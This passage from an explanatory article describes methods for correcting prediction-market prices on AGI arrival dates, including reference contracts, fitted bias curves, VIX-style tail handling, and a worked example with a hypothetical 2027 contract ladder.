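A reference contract covers an event that almost everyone considers impossible and has the same exchange and deadline as the AGI contract. Polymarket's contract on the return of Jesus Christ could be the reference for a contract on AGI by the end of 2026. Its price is almost entirely distortion, so subtracting it from the AGI price should remove a similar distortion.

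The model of waiting costs gives a more exact formula. If both contracts trade at the lowest price sellers accept, the reference contract costs R = 1 − d, where d is the discount factor. An AGI contract with probability q costs P = 1 − (1 − q)d. Solving for q gives

q = (P − R) / (1 − R)

If the AGI contract trades at 4 cents and the reference contract at 2, the probability is 2/98, or about 2%. For cheap contracts, this is nearly the same as subtracting the reference price from the AGI price.

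The formula overcorrects if the AGI contract trades below the sellers' limit. Traders who disagree about AGI may trade at a price between the two limits, while a contract on an impossible event has few sincere buyers, and only competition among sellers holds its price down. The reference contract's price can also be distorted, as the Jesus Christ contract's was in February 2026. Subtracting that price then would have cut the AGI probability too far. The two contracts should have the same tick, fees, interest and rewards for posting orders.

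The method works badly for the late tail. Traders who bet against a late AGI date buy YES, which pays soon after an announcement, so a reference contract with the same deadline overstates the cost of waiting.

### Recalibrate with a measured bias

A forecaster can also convert prices into probabilities with a curve, such as Le's, that was fitted to past contracts. For a political contract priced at 70 cents one week before it closes, Le's slope alone gives a probability of about 83%.

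The curve should come from similar contracts with a similar amount of time left before their deadlines, but there are hardly any for AGI. Le's model predicts poorly when tested on a category it wasn't fitted to. On Polymarket, 42.5% of the markets, including technology launches, fall into an "other" group without a slope of its own. The slope also varies with trade size: on Kalshi's political contracts, it was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100.

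Even a curve fitted to the right kind of contract may not help. Qiu and Qiu fitted a flexible curve to 1,585 Polymarket temperature events from December to May and applied it to 310 events in July. Log loss, a standard measure of error, fell only from 1.4450 to 1.4445, and none of the three measures they used improved significantly. There was little to correct because most of the cheap and mid-priced contracts were already priced close to accurately.

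A curve from short-dated contracts can be wrong in either direction for AGI. It includes little of the cost of waiting for years, which would make the correction too small. It may also include errors that an AGI contract doesn't have, such as the effect of a one-cent price floor on contracts that were nearly decided. Le's curve is entirely extrapolated below 5 cents.

A forecaster should correct a given price with either the reference contract or the curve, because applying one after the other would count the cost of locked-up money twice.

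### How others handle thin tails

Cboe, an exchange operator, faces a similar problem with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility calculated from the prices of S&P 500 options. Options that pay only after an extreme move are cheap and often have no buyers. Cboe starts near the current level of the market and works outward in each direction, leaving out any option whose bid or ask is zero. After two such options in a row, it ignores all options further out.

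In a bucket ladder on AGI, this rule would erase a tail made of many small probabilities. If twelve yearly ranges each had a 0.2% chance and no bids, the forecaster would drop all twelve and lose 2.4% of the total probability. The rule is safer at the early end of a cumulative ladder, because the next rung still includes the probability of the earlier dates.

The rule also makes the result depend on who happens to be bidding at that moment. On August 5, 2024, the VIX rose from 23.9 to over 65 before the stock market opened. Li and Askanazi (2025), in *Demystify the Surge in VIX*, recalculated it from the quotes. At one point bids disappeared on a long run of options, and their calculated value dropped to about 35, compared with 48 shortly before. (Cboe has a filter that holds back sudden drops like this.)

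Thin quotes also inflated the index. The midpoint of one option that pays after a large market fall went from about $0.70 on August 2 to $50.25 on August 5, as the gap between its bid and ask widened from $0.20 to more than $15. Li and Askanazi conclude that higher midpoints, rather than the inclusion of more extreme options, caused most of the surge. VIX futures stayed below 35. A forecaster who takes midpoints from an AGI ladder on a single day could see a similar jump, so comparing quotes from several days is better.

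Crosier keeps all the probability in the tail but has to assume how far out it lies. Kalshi's temperature ladders end in open ranges such as "90°F or higher". Crosier spreads the probability in such a range over the next fifteen degrees, giving each degree 0.55 times as much as the one before, which puts 95% of it in the first five. As a check, Crosier repeats the analysis with the median, which doesn't depend on this assumption. The mean and median agree to within 0.05°F.

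For an AGI ladder, however, the mean date depends heavily on the assumed decay ratio. With the same decay per year, an 8% late tail would lie on average about 2 years past the last deadline. A ratio of 0.95 would put it about 20 years past the deadline and make the mean date 17 months later. There are no past AGI dates from which to choose the ratio, and part of the tail may represent the chance that AGI never arrives.

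Angelini tries five ways of dividing the probability within a range, such as counting it all at the midpoint or spreading it evenly. In all five, traders see more risk of high inflation after an upward surprise. A 0.1-point surprise raises the estimated probability of inflation above 0.3% by 3.9 to 5.7 points, depending on the method. Further out, above 0.5%, the increase is 1.9 to 4.0 points, so the highest estimate is about twice the lowest.

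### A worked example

Suppose it is the start of 2027 and an exchange with one-cent ticks offers a cumulative ladder on an AGI announcement:

| Deadline | Last trade | Bid/ask | Limits | Starting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2027 | 3¢ | None/1¢ | 0–1% | No single value |
| Before 2028 | 5¢ | 3/5¢ | 3–5% | 4% |
| Before 2030 | 24¢ | 24/28¢ | 24–28% | 26% |
| Before 2033 | 61¢ | 57/61¢ | 57–61% | 59% |
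| Before 2036 | 93¢ | 88/93¢ | 88–92% | 90% |
| Before 2040 | 87¢ | 87/92¢ | 88–92% | 90% |

The last trades would imply a −6% chance of AGI from 2036 to 2039. The midpoints of the final two rungs, 90.5 and 89.5 cents, are also in the wrong order, so both get their average, 90%. The ladder is cumulative, so it has no overround to remove.

Suppose the exchange also lists a contract on an impossible event happening by the end of 2027, with a midpoint of 2 cents. The formula lowers the chance of AGI before 2028 from 4% to 2%. If the 2 cents reflect only the return traders give up while waiting to be paid, that return is about 2% a year.

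At that rate, a reference contract that runs to the end of 2039 could cost 23 cents. Subtracting this from the 10-cent price of NO on the last rung would give a negative probability for the late tail. The calculation is more sensible if it allows for the early payout on YES. The ladder implies an average wait of nearly five years for an announcement before 2040, so the late tail could be as small as 1%. This is a lower limit rather than an estimate, because it assumes that YES trades at the most buyers would pay.

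The other rows in the next table apply the bias measurements from Kalshi. The median dates assume that probability is spread evenly between deadlines.

| Correction | AGI before 2028 | AGI in 2040 or later, or never | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 10.0% | March 2032 |
| Reference contract | 2.0% | As low as 1% | Not corrected |
| Straight line from Bürgi and colleagues | 2.4% | 8.7% | March 2032 |
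| Le, average slope | 1.5% | 5.2% | February 2032 |
| Le, politics slope | 0.4% | 2.2% | February 2032 |
| Le, entertainment slope | 4.5% | 10.8% | March 2032 |

Allowing for the quotes as well, a forecaster could reasonably report a chance of about 0.5% to 5% that AGI arrives before 2028, and about 1% to 12% that it arrives in 2040 or later, or never. These ranges are not confidence intervals. Three of the corrections put the early tail between 1.5% and 2.4%, but their agreement is weak evidence because all three assume that this longshot is overpriced.

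### Which summaries need little correction

The medians in the table span only about four weeks, since corrections that push prices away from 50 cents have little effect on prices near it. The gap between bid and ask matters more in this example. The median is in mid-May 2032 if the true probabilities are at the bids on the 2030 and 2033 rungs, and at the start of 2032 if they are at the asks.

Other errors can still move the median. If traders gave up 2% a year, the median could be anywhere from December 2031 to August 2032. If the 59-cent rung were underpriced by 7 points for any reason, the median would move to October 2031.

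The probability of a wide interval around the median is also fairly stable in relative terms. The chance of AGI from 2028 to 2039 rises from 86% without correction to 97% with the steepest slope, while the same correction divides the early tail's probability by ten. A forecaster who needs a single date should use the median, because the mean and the 95th percentile depend too much on the late tail.

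### The danger of erasing a real tail

A low price can be too low. Angelini sorted 40 inflation reports by the probability that Kalshi traders gave to monthly inflation above 0.4%. In the lowest third, the average probability was 0.4%, but inflation exceeded the threshold in one report out of 14, or 7.1%. A single case is weak evidence, since there would be one about 5% of the time even if the traders' average probability were correct. Still, applying Le's average slope would have cut that probability to 0.07%, when it already looked too low.

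Removing a real tail can also worsen a forecaster's score more than keeping a false one. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If the true chance of AGI next year is 3% and the forecast is 0.2%, the average loss is 0.054 higher than if the forecast had matched the true chance. If the true chance is 0.2% and the forecast is 3%, it is 0.023 higher. A forecaster who can't tell which probability is right should therefore keep some of the tail.

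The effect on decisions may be even more lopsided. Someone preparing for AGI next year might act the same way at 2% as at 4%, but do nothing at 0.2%. That person needs to see the uncorrected price next to the corrected range, and the reason for each cut, especially when part of the price may reflect a real possibility, such as an exchange accepting a vague announcement.
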